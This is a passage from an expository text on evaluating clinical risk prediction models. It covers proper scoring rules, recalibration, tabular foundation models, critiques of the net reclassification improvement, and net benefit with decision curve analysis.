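A measure is proper if no wrong set of probabilities can beat the correct ones on average. The Brier score has this property. Suppose a patient's true risk is q and the score gives p. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens, with probability q, and p² if it doesn't. Its average is

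q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The score does not affect the first term on the right. The second is smallest when p equals q, so the best strategy is to give the true risk. The same holds for log loss.

The absolute difference between p and y, without squaring, does not have this property. For a patient with a true risk of 20%, an estimate of 20% has an average absolute error of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while an estimate of 0% has an average absolute error of 0.20. A score therefore does best on this measure by assigning 0% to every patient whose true risk is below 50%.

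The share of people classified correctly is also improper at most thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues ran a simulation with a threshold of 10% and a prevalence of about 30%. The true probabilities classified 41% of people correctly. The researchers then divided every risk below 50% by ten and pushed the others close to 100%. These distorted risks classified 74% of people correctly, although their Brier score was worse (0.232 against 0.177).

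The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, which means that only the correct probabilities achieve the best average result. Van Calster and colleagues call the AUROC semi-proper because wrong probabilities cannot score better than the correct ones, but can score equally well if they rank patients in the same order.

Recalibrating ADNEX gave the team a test of these distinctions on real patients.

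| Measure | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | Strictly proper | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log loss per woman (lower is better) | Strictly proper | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| AUROC | Semi-proper | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Classified correctly at 10% threshold | Improper | 79% | 69% |
| F1 at 10% threshold | Improper | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Average absolute error (lower is better) | Improper | 0.243 | 0.237 |

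F1, a popular measure in machine learning, combines positive predictive value and sensitivity into one number. Both F1 and the share of correct classifications fell. The average absolute error improved, so an improper measure can change in the right direction, but it doesn't do so reliably.

After recalibration, ADNEX's observed-to-expected ratio and calibration slope were both exactly 1. The method guarantees those values, because the team fitted the correction to the same 894 women on whom it then measured the result.

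### Logistic recalibration, step by step

Logistic recalibration uses the same regression as the calibration slope, but applies the answer to future patients:

1. Collect the score's estimates for a sample of local patients whose outcomes are known.
2. Convert each estimated risk p into log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)].
3. Fit the regression to find the intercept a and slope b that best match the outcomes.
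4. For each new patient, multiply the log odds by b, add a, and convert the result back into a risk.

Suppose the regression gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.8. A patient at 40% has log odds of −0.41, which the correction lowers to −0.82, a risk of 30%. A patient at 5% has log odds of −2.94, which it raises to −2.86, a risk of 5.4%. As long as b is positive, the order of patients stays the same, so recalibration cannot repair poor discrimination. A simpler version of recalibration fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. Machine-learning researchers call a very similar method to the full version Platt scaling.

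Correcting a score's average prediction alone may not be enough. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, tested three cardiovascular scores on 79,497 Chinese adults. These were the American Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) from 2013, a Chinese score and the newer American PREVENT. For every 100 events that the PCE predicted in men, only 65 occurred. The team recalibrated the scores on 60% of the participants, separately for each sex, and tested the results on the other 40%. Replacing the PCE's average risk and average risk-factor levels with local ones brought the observed-to-expected ratio for men to 0.98 but left the calibration slope at 0.66, so estimates for high-risk men were still too high. Adjusting the slope as well brought it to 1.01 and cut the average error from 1.5 percentage points to 0.3.

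### Should rivals be compared before or after recalibration?

In their original forms, the three scores in the Chinese study differed widely in calibration among men. For every 100 events predicted, men had 65 with the PCE, 82 with China-PAR (the Chinese score) and 129 with PREVENT. But the scores ranked men almost equally well, with c-statistics of 0.675, 0.685 and 0.685. After full recalibration, the average error for men was between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points for all three.

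Larger comparisons also found that scores performed similarly after recalibration. In *Equalization of four cardiovascular risk algorithms after systematic recalibration* (2019), Pennells, Kaptoge and colleagues compared four scores recommended by guidelines, using data on 360,737 people from 86 studies in 22 countries. The scores' performance varied substantially at first but was nearly equal after recalibration. With the original scores, doctors would have had to start statins in 44 to 51 people at high risk to prevent one cardiovascular event, depending on the score. After recalibration, the figure was 37 to 39. *Cardiovascular risk prediction in type 2 diabetes* compared 22 scores and found that most were almost perfectly calibrated after researchers adjusted them on a tenth of the data.

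The reason to compare scores after recalibration is that a score may win in its original form only because it was built in a place with an event rate similar to the local one. If a simple local correction removes that advantage, the choice should rest on what the correction cannot improve, mainly how well each score ranks patients.

The argument for comparing scores before recalibration is that doctors usually apply the published version. British men assessed with Framingham received its inflated estimates, so comparing QRISK2 with a recalibrated Framingham would have understated the difference patients experienced. Recalibration also requires local patients with known outcomes. For a ten-year risk, these patients must have entered the study at least ten years ago, and their event rate may no longer apply. The Chinese participants, for example, joined in 2006 and 2007.

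A hospital that will install a score unchanged should give more weight to results for the original versions, and a health system with the data and staff to recalibrate should give more weight to results for the recalibrated versions. Researchers can report both with little extra work. Readers should distrust comparisons in which a team fits its new score to local patients and tests it against an old score that nobody has adjusted. Much of the apparent improvement may then come from recalibration, and the old score's miscalibration can also inflate the net reclassification improvement.

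### Do newer machine-learning models avoid the problem?

Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained on millions of simulated data tables. A hospital gives the model a table of past patients and their outcomes, and the model estimates risks for new patients without being fitted to the hospital's data. If the training on simulated tables also makes the model's probabilities reliable, hospitals might need data from fewer patients to obtain calibrated risks.

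Ebrahim tested this in October 2026 with three current models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2. The main study used simulated patients whose true risks were known, because real data record only whether a patient had the event. Ebrahim registered the analysis plan before the main run. The comparison method was FLIC, a form of logistic regression designed to stay stable when events are few.

The foundation models helped most with very small samples. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, FLIC's estimates were too extreme, with typical calibration slopes of 0.72 to 0.75. TabPFN-3.5's slopes were closer to 1 and, if anything, slightly too high. In 1,000 randomly drawn study designs, each foundation model was clearly closer to the true risks than FLIC in 25% to 38% of the designs it could run on, and clearly further away in none.

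With more patients, the advantage largely disappeared, and even 3,000 were often too few to produce a weakly calibrated model. Ebrahim counted a model as weakly calibrated if its average risk, intercept and slope were all close to ideal; the slope, for example, had to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 produced such a model in 63% to 83% of samples of 3,000 when the event rate was 10% or 30%, but in only 35% to 50% when it was 3%.

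TabICLv2 did much worse, apparently because of a single setting. Its default "temperature" of 0.9 makes every estimate more extreme. At an event rate of 10%, only 8% to 13% of samples of 3,000 gave a weakly calibrated model. Changing the temperature to 1.0 raised this to between 62% and 71%. A hospital that checked only how the model ranked patients would have no reason to suspect the setting.

Ebrahim also tried the models on real patients in an exploratory analysis. In one data set of stroke patients, 80% of the development group died or were left dependent, compared with 55% of the test group. Every model greatly overestimated risk in the test group, with an average error of 20 to 22 percentage points for FLIC and the foundation models. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients reduced this error to about two points or less.

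In one simulated setting, recalibrating on only 100 patients raised TabPFN-3.5's average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, because the correction fitted chance variation in the sample. Even recalibrating on 500 patients increased the error somewhat when the model had already learned from 3,000 people in the same population. Ebrahim therefore advises recalibrating on at least 500 local patients when the development sample was small or the population differs, and leaving the model unchanged when it was developed on a large sample of the same population.

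## The net reclassification improvement and the case against it

Cook proposed the reclassification table as an alternative to the c-statistic. It sorts people into risk categories twice, once by the old score and once by the new, and shows how many would change category and might therefore get different treatment. This is the table for the invented cohort of 1,000 people, with one decision threshold at 20%.

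| | New score below 20% | New score 20% or above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events, old score below 20% | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Events, old score 20% or above | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Non-events, old score below 20% | 660 | 60 | 720 |
| Non-events, old score 20% or above | 24 | 156 | 180 |

Switching scores moves 98 people across the 20% threshold, 70 up and 28 down. Shuffling people at random would also move many of them, so we need to check how many of those who moved had the event. Of the 70 who moved up, 10 had it, and of the 28 who moved down, 4 did. The observed risk was 14% in both groups, so as a group, the people who moved down were correctly reclassified and those who moved up were not. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues made the same check on the patients whom QRISK2 moved across the threshold.

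Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, describes a formal version of this check. A test similar to Hosmer-Lemeshow compares expected and observed events in every cell of the table, once with each score's estimates. If the new score is better, its estimates should fit the observed events in cells where the old score's do not. Cook recommends at least four risk categories and notes that the method produces two p-values but no overall measure of the improvement.

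### One number from the table

In 2008, Michael Pencina and colleagues proposed such a measure in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*. They called it the net reclassification improvement, or NRI:

NRI = (share of events moved up − share of events moved down) + (share of non-events moved down − share of non-events moved up)

In the invented cohort, 10 of the 100 people with the event move up and 4 move down, so the event part is 10/100 − 4/100 = +0.06. Of the 900 people without the event, 24 move down and 60 move up, so the non-event part is 24/900 − 60/900 = −0.04. The NRI is 0.06 − 0.04 = +0.02.

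The new score moved 34 people in the right direction (10 events up and 24 non-events down) and 64 in the wrong one. On balance, it classifies 30 more people wrongly, which is 3% of the cohort. The NRI is still positive because it adds shares of two different groups, one of 100 people and the other of 900. The sum is not a proportion of all patients, so it does not mean that the new score correctly reclassifies 2% of them. Its maximum is 2, as Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013) point out in their critical review, *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*.

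The same gap appears in real data. In *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement*, Mühlenbruch, Kuxhaus and colleagues (2015) added family history to a German score for type 2 diabetes, using five risk categories. Among the 727 participants who developed diabetes, 134 moved to a higher category and 89 to a lower one, a net 6.2% in the right direction. Among the 21,119 who did not, 2,582 moved down and 1,782 moved up, a net 3.8%. The NRI is the sum of the two, 0.10, but the net share of all participants who moved in the right direction is 3.9%.

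When there is only one threshold, the event part of the NRI is just the change in sensitivity, and the non-event part is just the change in specificity.

In 2011, Pencina and two co-authors published a category-free NRI, which needs no thresholds. Any rise in a person's estimated risk counts as a move up, even from 10% to 10.01%, and any fall counts as a move down. They also published a weighted NRI, in which researchers put a value on each kind of correct move.

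The 2008 paper had introduced a companion measure, the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI). For each score, researchers subtract the average estimated risk of people without the event from the average for people with it. The IDI is the new score's difference minus the old score's.

### Why it spread

Researchers who tested promising markers were used to seeing the c-statistic barely move. The NRI usually gave them a larger number that seemed more relevant to treatment decisions. In 2009, the American Heart Association published a statement on evaluating new markers of cardiovascular risk. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, cite it for the view that the NRI is more sensitive than the AUROC to clinically important changes in risk.

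Tzoulaki and colleagues found 51 papers that used reclassification methods in the first three years. By the end of June 2013, the NRI had more than 1,200 citations. The work was often poor. In 2014, Leening, Vedder and colleagues reviewed 67 papers from leading general medical journals and found incomplete descriptions of methods, wrong calculations and common misinterpretations.

Careful reporting would have prevented those mistakes. Other criticisms concern the measure itself, and they apply even when researchers calculate and describe it correctly.

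### Useless markers that look useful

Testing a model on new people normally guards against overly optimistic results, but Pepe, Janes and colleagues showed that it can fail to do so with the NRI. They used a published set of 10,000 simulated people followed for ten years. Each person had a baseline risk score and five markers, one that predicted cardiovascular events and four that were random noise. They fitted logistic regressions to data from 419 people and tested the models on the other 9,581.

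| Added to the baseline score | Change in AUROC | Category-free NRI | NRI with one threshold at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The useful marker | +0.034 | +0.690 | +0.065 |
| The four useless markers | −0.012 | +0.129 | +0.023 |

Adding noise made the predictions worse, and the AUROC fell accordingly, but both versions of the NRI rose. Every result in the table was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The team then repeated the exercise 100 times with new random samples. The useless markers produced a significantly positive category-free NRI in 62% of the repeats and a significantly positive one-threshold NRI in 82%, but never a significant rise in the AUROC.

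The test samples in that experiment were very large, which makes small effects statistically significant. *Net risk reclassification p values* (Janes, Li and Pepe, 2014) used more typical sizes, with 420 people for fitting and 420 or 840 for testing. Useless markers still had a significantly positive NRI in 18.8% to 34.4% of test samples, and in 63.0% of the samples used for fitting. The likelihood-ratio test, a standard way to check whether an added predictor improves a model's fit by more than chance, gave false positives about 5% of the time, as expected.

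The blog post *Net Reclassification Index* (2015) explains how this can happen. A model fitted to a limited sample never gives a useless marker a weight of exactly zero, so the marker shifts each person's log odds up or down at random. Equal shifts in log odds are not equal in percentage points. For someone with a risk of 5%, doubling the odds raises the risk to 9.5%, while halving them lowers it only to 2.6%. To keep the model's average prediction correct, a greater number of small falls must balance the larger rises. Most low-risk people therefore get slightly lower estimates, and a rise becomes more likely as a person's risk increases. People who go on to have the event tend to have higher risks, so more of them move up. The NRI depends only on the direction of each move, not its size, so it comes out positive.

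### Rewarding exaggeration

The category-free NRI can show a false gain even without a random marker. Suppose a score correctly assigns a 30% risk to 100 people and a 10% risk to another 100, so 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second have the event. A new score uses the same information but exaggerates, assigning 40% to the first group and 5% to the second. Of the 40 people with the event, 30 move up and 10 move down, which contributes +0.50. Of the 160 people without it, 90 move down and 70 move up, which contributes +0.125. The NRI is their sum, 0.625.

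The new score contains no information that the old one lacked, and its predicted risks are wrong. The AUROC is the same for both, and the Brier score worsens from 0.150 to 0.156. Like the NRI, the IDI wrongly shows an improvement here, of 0.047.

Neither the NRI nor the IDI is proper in the sense used earlier, because a wrong set of probabilities can beat the correct ones. Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, demonstrated this with simulations and data on cancer patients. In one simulation they started from the model that had generated the data, the best model possible, and still "improved" on it by these measures without adding any information. They warn that researchers could inflate the NRI or the IDI by accident or on purpose, which is not possible with the AUROC or the Brier score. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The Net Reclassification Index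 (NRI)*, proved mathematically, for one case, that an incorrect model containing a useless marker has a positive NRI.

Defenders of the NRI, including Leening, Steyerberg and Pencina, replied in the same journal with *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (2014). They argued that the example given by Hilden and Gerds did not apply because maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting these models, automatically makes the average estimate correct. In their view, researchers should make sure that both models are calibrated before asking what a marker adds, which may mean recalibrating both if they come from another population.

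This works for the exaggerating score because recalibration would return its estimates to 30% and 10%, and the NRI would fall to zero.

But a correct average prediction isn't enough to stop the useless markers from raising the NRI. Pepe and colleagues found these false gains with ordinary logistic regressions, and the explanation in the blog post starts from models whose averages are right. Correcting the slope as well should help, because noise makes estimates too extreme, but Hilden and Gerds doubted that recalibration would solve every problem. Even if it does, researchers have to show with other measures that both models are well calibrated before they can trust the NRI. They don't need this precaution against false gains when they use the AUROC or the Brier score.

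### Five answers from one marker

The NRI also depends on where researchers set the cutoffs between risk categories. Kerr and colleagues illustrate this with the coronary artery calcium score, which measures calcium deposits in the heart's arteries. Their data came from 5,878 participants in an American study, 209 of whom had a coronary event during a median follow-up of 5.8 years. The old model used the Framingham risk factors and race to estimate five-year risk, and the new model added the calcium score.

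| Version of the NRI | Events | Non-events | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 3% | +0.029 | +0.055 | 0.08 |
| One threshold, at 10% | +0.191 | −0.027 | 0.16 |
| Three categories, divided at 3% and 10% | +0.225 | +0.023 | 0.25 |
| Only people between 3% and 10% on the old model | +0.29 | +0.26 | 0.55 |
| Category-free | +0.378 | +0.319 | 0.70 |

The marker and the participants are the same in every row. A researcher could report 0.70 to make calcium look impressive or 0.08 to dismiss it.

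The 0.55 follows from the counts Kerr and colleagues give for the middle category. Doctors care about this group because a further test is most likely to change the treatment of people whose risk is neither clearly low nor clearly high. But calculating the NRI for this group alone biases it. Within the middle category, people with the event tend to be nearer the upper line and people without it nearer the lower one, so even random changes in predicted risk move more people with the event up than down, and more people without it down than up. The full NRI offsets this by counting people who move into the middle from the outer categories, whom the restricted version leaves out. Cook warns that the restricted result can be large and statistically significant even when the marker adds nothing. Statisticians have worked out a correction, which requires data on people at every level of risk.

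With three or more categories, some moves matter more than others. A person with the event who drops from high risk to low risk may lose both drug treatment and lifestyle advice, while one who drops to medium risk may lose only the drugs. The NRI counts both as one move down. In the German diabetes data, more than half of the downward moves among people who stayed free of diabetes (1,415 of 2,582) were from the second-lowest category, with a five-year risk of 0.88% to 2.37%, to the lowest. It is hard to see what a doctor would do differently for most of these people.

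The calcium data have a similar problem. Among participants without an event, 697 moved from medium to low risk and 244 from medium to high. If needless drugs are much worse than needless lifestyle advice, the harm to the 244 could outweigh the benefit to the 697. Readers can't tell this from the non-event part of the NRI, which is +0.023.

The category-free version needs no thresholds, but it counts changes too small to matter. In the calcium study, the new estimate was within one percentage point of the old one for 21% of participants who had an event and 53% of those who did not.

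It is also a poor measure of how much a marker improves a particular score. Pencina and colleagues had described a marker with a category-free NRI of 0.622 as having a strong effect. Kerr and colleagues added this marker to four models, from one that was no better than guessing to one with an AUROC of 0.99, and the NRI was 0.622 every time. Such a marker would raise an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.71 but an AUROC of 0.99 only to about 0.992, by the formula given earlier for combining independent markers. As Cook notes, the category-free NRI behaves like a measure of how strongly the marker is associated with the event, much as an odds ratio does. That is useful to know about a marker, but researchers had started looking for better measures because of the odds ratio's limits.

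Defenders and critics agree that researchers should use risk categories that guidelines already tie to treatment, and should fix them before seeing the results. This prevents researchers from choosing thresholds because they give favorable results, but it does not settle how much weight each move between categories should get.

### How many false alarms is one event worth?

Adding the two parts of the NRI implicitly weights one kind of error against the other. In the invented cohort, one extra event found adds 1/100 to the NRI and one extra false alarm subtracts 1/900, so finding one event makes up for nine false alarms. This weighting depends only on the prevalence, not on anyone's choice.

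The doctors in the cohort act at a risk of 20%, which means they accept up to four false alarms for each event found. The new score finds six more events but raises 36 more false alarms, or six for each extra event. Because six is below the NRI's rate of nine, the new score has a positive NRI, even though the doctors should reject it by their own standard of four.

With one threshold, moving a group of people above it raises the NRI whenever the group's event rate is higher than the prevalence, wherever the threshold is set. Moving the 70 people up raised the NRI because their event rate was 14%, above the cohort's 10%, even though it was below the 20% at which the doctors would act.

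Kerr and colleagues consider counting every person equally, which turns the NRI into the net share of people who move to a more suitable category. For calcium with a threshold of 10%, this changes the NRI from +0.16 to −0.02, because 156 extra false alarms outnumber 40 extra events found. They use this figure to show what is hard to see in the sum, but do not recommend it as a replacement.

Alba and colleagues did recommend it, under the name "absolute NRI". Leening and Pencina (2018), in *Absolute vs additive net reclassification index*, objected that counting everyone equally also sets a trade-off between missed events and unnecessary treatment, and usually a worse one. Equal counting makes sense only for a decision threshold of exactly 50%. In preventing heart disease, it would mean leaving nine people who will have an event untreated so that ten others could avoid unnecessary treatment.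 The American guideline threshold of 7.5% implies that, setting prevalence aside, a change in sensitivity matters 12.3 times as much as a change in specificity.

| False alarms accepted per extra event found | Invented cohort, 20% threshold | Calcium study, 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| According to the NRI | 9 | 27 |
| According to the decision threshold | 4 | 9 |
| Counting every person equally | 1 | 1 |
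| What the new score or model requires | 6 | 3.9 |

In the calcium study, the new model produces about four extra false alarms for each extra event it detects. At a 10% threshold, up to nine would be acceptable, so the trade is worthwhile if that threshold is right. Kerr and colleagues call the additional false alarms an important problem with adding calcium, which seems too harsh given these figures. The NRI has the correct sign here, but it would have had the same sign if the model had produced 20 extra false alarms per extra event.

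The weighted NRI replaces the accidental exchange rate with a deliberate one. For a single threshold, it is

weighted NRI = [s₁ × (events moved up − events moved down) + s₂ × (non-events moved down − non-events moved up)] / number of people

where s₁ is the value of correctly flagging a person who will have the event, and s₂ is the value of sparing a person who will not. In the invented cohort, the 20% threshold makes s₂ a quarter of s₁. With s₁ set to 1, the result is (6 − 0.25 × 36)/1,000 = −0.003, so the new score is slightly worse.

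This repair works, but it turns the NRI into a measure that already existed. Kerr and colleagues prove that the weighted NRI equals the change in net benefit, and they see no reason to give that measure a second name. People whom both scores put in the same category add the same amount to each score's net benefit, so only those who change category affect the difference.

Pencina and colleagues also suggested setting the threshold at the event rate when no clinical threshold is available. The exchange rate built into the NRI then matches the threshold, and Cook notes that this version is a proper measure of discrimination, but it can still be useless to a doctor. In the Women's Health Study, the average ten-year risk was about 3%. A threshold at that level would label about 28% of the women high risk, although American guidelines recommend considering statins only when the risk reaches 7.5%.

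### P-values and confidence intervals

Many papers report only that an NRI is "significant", partly because nobody has established how large an NRI needs to be to matter. The 2008 paper supplied a formula for the p-value. According to Kerr and colleagues, nobody had validated the test, and the formula treats the fitted model's weights as exact. The weights are estimates and would differ somewhat in another sample.

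Ignoring this uncertainty can make a result look far more precise than it is. In the calcium study, the non-event part of the category-free NRI was 0.319, and the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.294 to 0.344. Kerr and colleagues also used the bootstrap, which measures how much the result varies across repeated samples drawn from the study's own participants. The bootstrap interval was 0.257 to 0.382, two and a half times as wide.

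Janes and colleagues' call for an end to NRI p-values in scientific papers has met little resistance. In their German diabetes paper, Mühlenbruch and colleagues, including Pencina himself, accept the advice against testing and offer a way to show uncertainty instead. They plot the event part of the NRI against the non-event part and draw an ellipse around the values that the data support. The ellipse can lead to a different conclusion from two separate intervals. For example, the interval for the event part, 0.022 to 0.102, excludes 0.02, but the ellipse includes an event part of 0.02 together with a non-event part of 0.035.

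*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (Enserro and Miller, April 2025) tested several ways of calculating the intervals in simulated data, varying the event rate, the sample size and the strength of the marker. Intervals that assume a bell curve were appropriate only when the marker was strong. The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled results, was the most reliable method. Its intervals covered the true value reasonably often and were the narrowest in nearly all the simulations.

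The usual test for a change in the AUROC has a related fault. It assumes that the change follows a normal distribution, which is not true when the added marker is useless. The error seems to make the test cautious, since Janes and colleagues rarely saw false positives from it. The likelihood-ratio test is better than either the AUROC test or the NRI test for checking whether a marker adds any information. Kerr and colleagues explain that once researchers have tested the marker's weight in the model, a separate test of the category-free NRI is redundant.

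Better confidence intervals are useful to people who report the NRI anyway, because they show how precisely a study has estimated it. But they don't make an exchange rate of nine false alarms per event any more suitable for a decision.

### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Kerr and colleagues want researchers to report the NRI separately for events and non-events, and they prefer net benefit when a single number is needed. Leening and Pencina also want separate reporting, so that readers can calculate the weighted NRI or net benefit with weights that suit the decision. Neither side defends reading the sum of the two parts as a percentage of patients.

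They still disagree about whether papers should report the sum at all. Pepe and colleagues recommend avoiding the NRI in practice. Cook's *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* is more tolerant. It recommends testing the marker, checking calibration and discrimination, and then using the category NRI where relevant risk categories exist, but warns that the category-free version may mislead.

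Pepe and colleagues have the stronger case. Careful authors can avoid the misreadings, and calibrated models reduce the false gains, but the NRI still uses prevalence to weigh true positives against false positives, which is not a sensible basis for a treatment decision. With one threshold, the NRI's two parts are useful, but they are easier to understand as changes in sensitivity and the false-positive rate. With several categories, the reclassification table is more informative than its NRI. The category-free version is the hardest to defend, since it is prone to false gains from miscalibration and its scale has no clinical meaning.

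### Still in use

Twelve years after the call to stop reporting NRI p-values, researchers still publish them. *Impact of comorbidities on treatment management and prognosis*, a December 2025 study of patients with anaplastic thyroid cancer, uses them to compare four ways of scoring other illnesses. *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction*, from August 2026, reports NRIs for genetic risk scores in several populations. Most were not significantly different from zero. The only significant one, 0.078 (p = 0.004) for poor kidney function in one group, came entirely from people without the condition, so the new method did not identify any more of the people who had it.

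The misreading of the net reclassification improvement as a percentage also persists. In October 2025, *Optimizing gestational diabetes diagnostic criteria to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* reported that new criteria for diabetes in pregnancy improved reclassification by 49.4% when predicting unusually large babies. The paper interprets this to mean that about half of the patients whose risk status changed were reclassified correctly. If so, the other half would have been reclassified incorrectly, and the new criteria would have produced no net gain in correct classifications.

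Other recent papers use the NRI more conventionally. *New 10-Year Atherosclerosis Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score* (February 2026), which presents a score for Asian and American Indian servicewomen, reports bootstrap intervals but still treats any positive NRI as a sign of better prediction. Researchers have also reported an NRI for PREVENT.

The NRI is also used to evaluate medical AI. *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (2026) compares an AI model with its rivals using the category-free NRI. It also reports the calibration slope, the Brier score and an analysis of net benefit, which give readers better evidence than the NRI does.

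Some researchers do follow the advice to report the NRI separately for events and non-events. *Counting co-occurring diseases to predict mortality is as accurate as multimorbidity indices*, published in June 2026, tests several ways of predicting death from the diseases a person has. In one comparison, a more elaborate model had an NRI of +0.70 among people who survived and −0.35 among people who died. The model had mostly lowered people's estimated risks, including those of many who went on to die, and the c-statistic had risen only from 0.72 to 0.73. On its own, the sum of +0.35 would have looked like a substantial improvement.

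## Net benefit and decision curves

With a single threshold, the NRI uses the prevalence to set how many false alarms offset one extra detected event. Net benefit uses the decision threshold instead, because anyone who chooses a threshold has already weighed false alarms against missed events.

### Why a threshold implies an exchange rate

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who will have the event, compared with leaving them untreated, and H the harm of treating someone who won't. A patient with risk p gains B with probability p and suffers H with probability 1 − p, so the expected value of treatment is

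p × B − (1 − p) × H

The decision threshold t is the risk at which treating and not treating are equally good. At that risk the two terms cancel out, so

H / B = t / (1 − t)

The right-hand side is the threshold expressed as odds. At a 10% threshold it is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so a surgeon who operates at that risk accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

Vickers and Elkin used this ratio to define net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a measure that reflected clinical consequences but required only the data on which researchers were already testing the model:

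net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of people assessed. The threshold does two jobs here. It determines whom the score flags, and it sets the weight of each false positive. Missed events have no term of their own, but they still count, because each one is a true positive lost.

### The invented cohort again

At the 20% threshold, net benefit subtracts a quarter of a true positive for each false positive. Among the 1,000 people, the old score gives 60 true positives and 180 false positives, and the new one gives 66 and 216.

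| Strategy | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Old score | 0.060 − 0.180 × 0.25 | 0.015 |
| New score | 0.066 − 0.216 × 0.25 | 0.012 |
| Treat everyone | 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per person assessed. Using the old score is as good as finding 15 events per 1,000 people with no false alarms, compared with 12 for the new score. The doctors should keep the old score, even though the new one had a positive NRI.

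A doctor who would accept more than six false alarms per event, the number the new score requires, might disagree. That doctor's threshold would be below 14%, so both scores would flag more people and the comparison would need new counts.

The NRI and net benefit agree in one situation. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* writes net benefit in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. In that form, replacing one score with another changes it by

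prevalence × change in sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × change in false-positive rate × t / (1 − t)

If t equals the prevalence, the second change is also multiplied by the prevalence. The whole expression then equals the prevalence times the one-threshold NRI, so the two measures have the same sign. If the doctors' threshold had been 10%, the same counts would have given 0.006 − 0.036/9 = +0.002, a tenth of the NRI of 0.02.

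Away from that point, net benefit and the one-threshold NRI can give different impressions of the same marker. McGeechan, Macaskill and colleagues (2014), in *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures*, added a marker to a score in simulated populations, keeping the threshold at 20% while varying the average risk. The gain in net benefit was greatest where the average risk was close to the threshold. The NRI had two peaks, one where the average risk was about half the threshold and one where the average risk was above the threshold. Researchers who used the NRI to decide where the marker would be most useful could therefore have picked the wrong population.

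### ADNEX against advanced surgery for everyone

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women with ovarian tumours. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 had a benign tumour, so its net benefit was

414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

That looks impressive until one calculates the net benefit of advanced surgery for every woman, which needs no model:

434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428

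Almost half the women had cancer, so a surgeon with a threshold of 10% already does well by operating extensively on everyone, and using ADNEX adds 0.014 to the net benefit.

Using ADNEX would spare 296 women a needless advanced operation, but 20 women with cancer would have conservative surgery. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine needless operations, those 20 cancers offset 180 of the 296 spared operations, leaving 116. This is equivalent to sparing 13 of every 100 women a needless advanced operation without missing any cancer. Dividing the difference in net benefit by the threshold odds of 1/9 gives the same answer (0.0144 × 9 = 0.13).

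The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, which a perfect score would reach by flagging everyone with the event and nobody else. Some researchers therefore divide net benefit by prevalence so that the maximum is 1. On that scale, ADNEX reaches 0.91 and advanced surgery for everyone reaches 0.88, so a high value means little without that comparison.

### How to read a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each strategy. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain it with an invented study of 100 men who have raised levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. The usual practice is to biopsy all of them, and 25 have an aggressive cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. These are the net benefits of the two strategies at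 four thresholds:

| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if marker positive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 15% | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| 20% | 0.063 | 0.095 |

The line for biopsying no one is flat at zero. The line for biopsying everyone starts at the prevalence, 0.25, and falls as the threshold rises, because each needless biopsy counts for more. It crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. The marker's line crosses the line for biopsying everyone at about 11%. Avoiding 25 needless biopsies outweighs missing three cancers only above that threshold.

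The curve is meant for comparing strategies at one threshold at a time. The values in every column of the table fall from top to bottom because cautious doctors give more weight to false alarms, not because the marker works worse for them.

Vickers and colleagues also plot an invented prediction model that has a higher net benefit than either the marker or biopsying everyone at nearly all thresholds from 5% to 20%. A urologist could adopt it without settling on an exact threshold. The urologist could not have concluded this from the model's AUROC of 0.822 and Brier score of 0.150, because neither measure has a cutoff at which a model becomes useful.

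### Choosing the thresholds to plot

Researchers need only the lowest and highest thresholds that a reasonable doctor or patient might hold, not a single correct one. They can get both by asking how many people a doctor would treat or test to find one event.

Vickers and colleagues imagine a urologist working out which risk thresholds for biopsy are reasonable. The urologist would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, a threshold of 10%, but has colleagues who might biopsy at 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, because that is roughly the risk of an average 70-year-old and because biopsy causes an infection in about 4% of men. An older man, or one who dislikes medical procedures, might wait until his risk was 15%, but few men would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The range of reasonable thresholds is therefore 5% to 20%.

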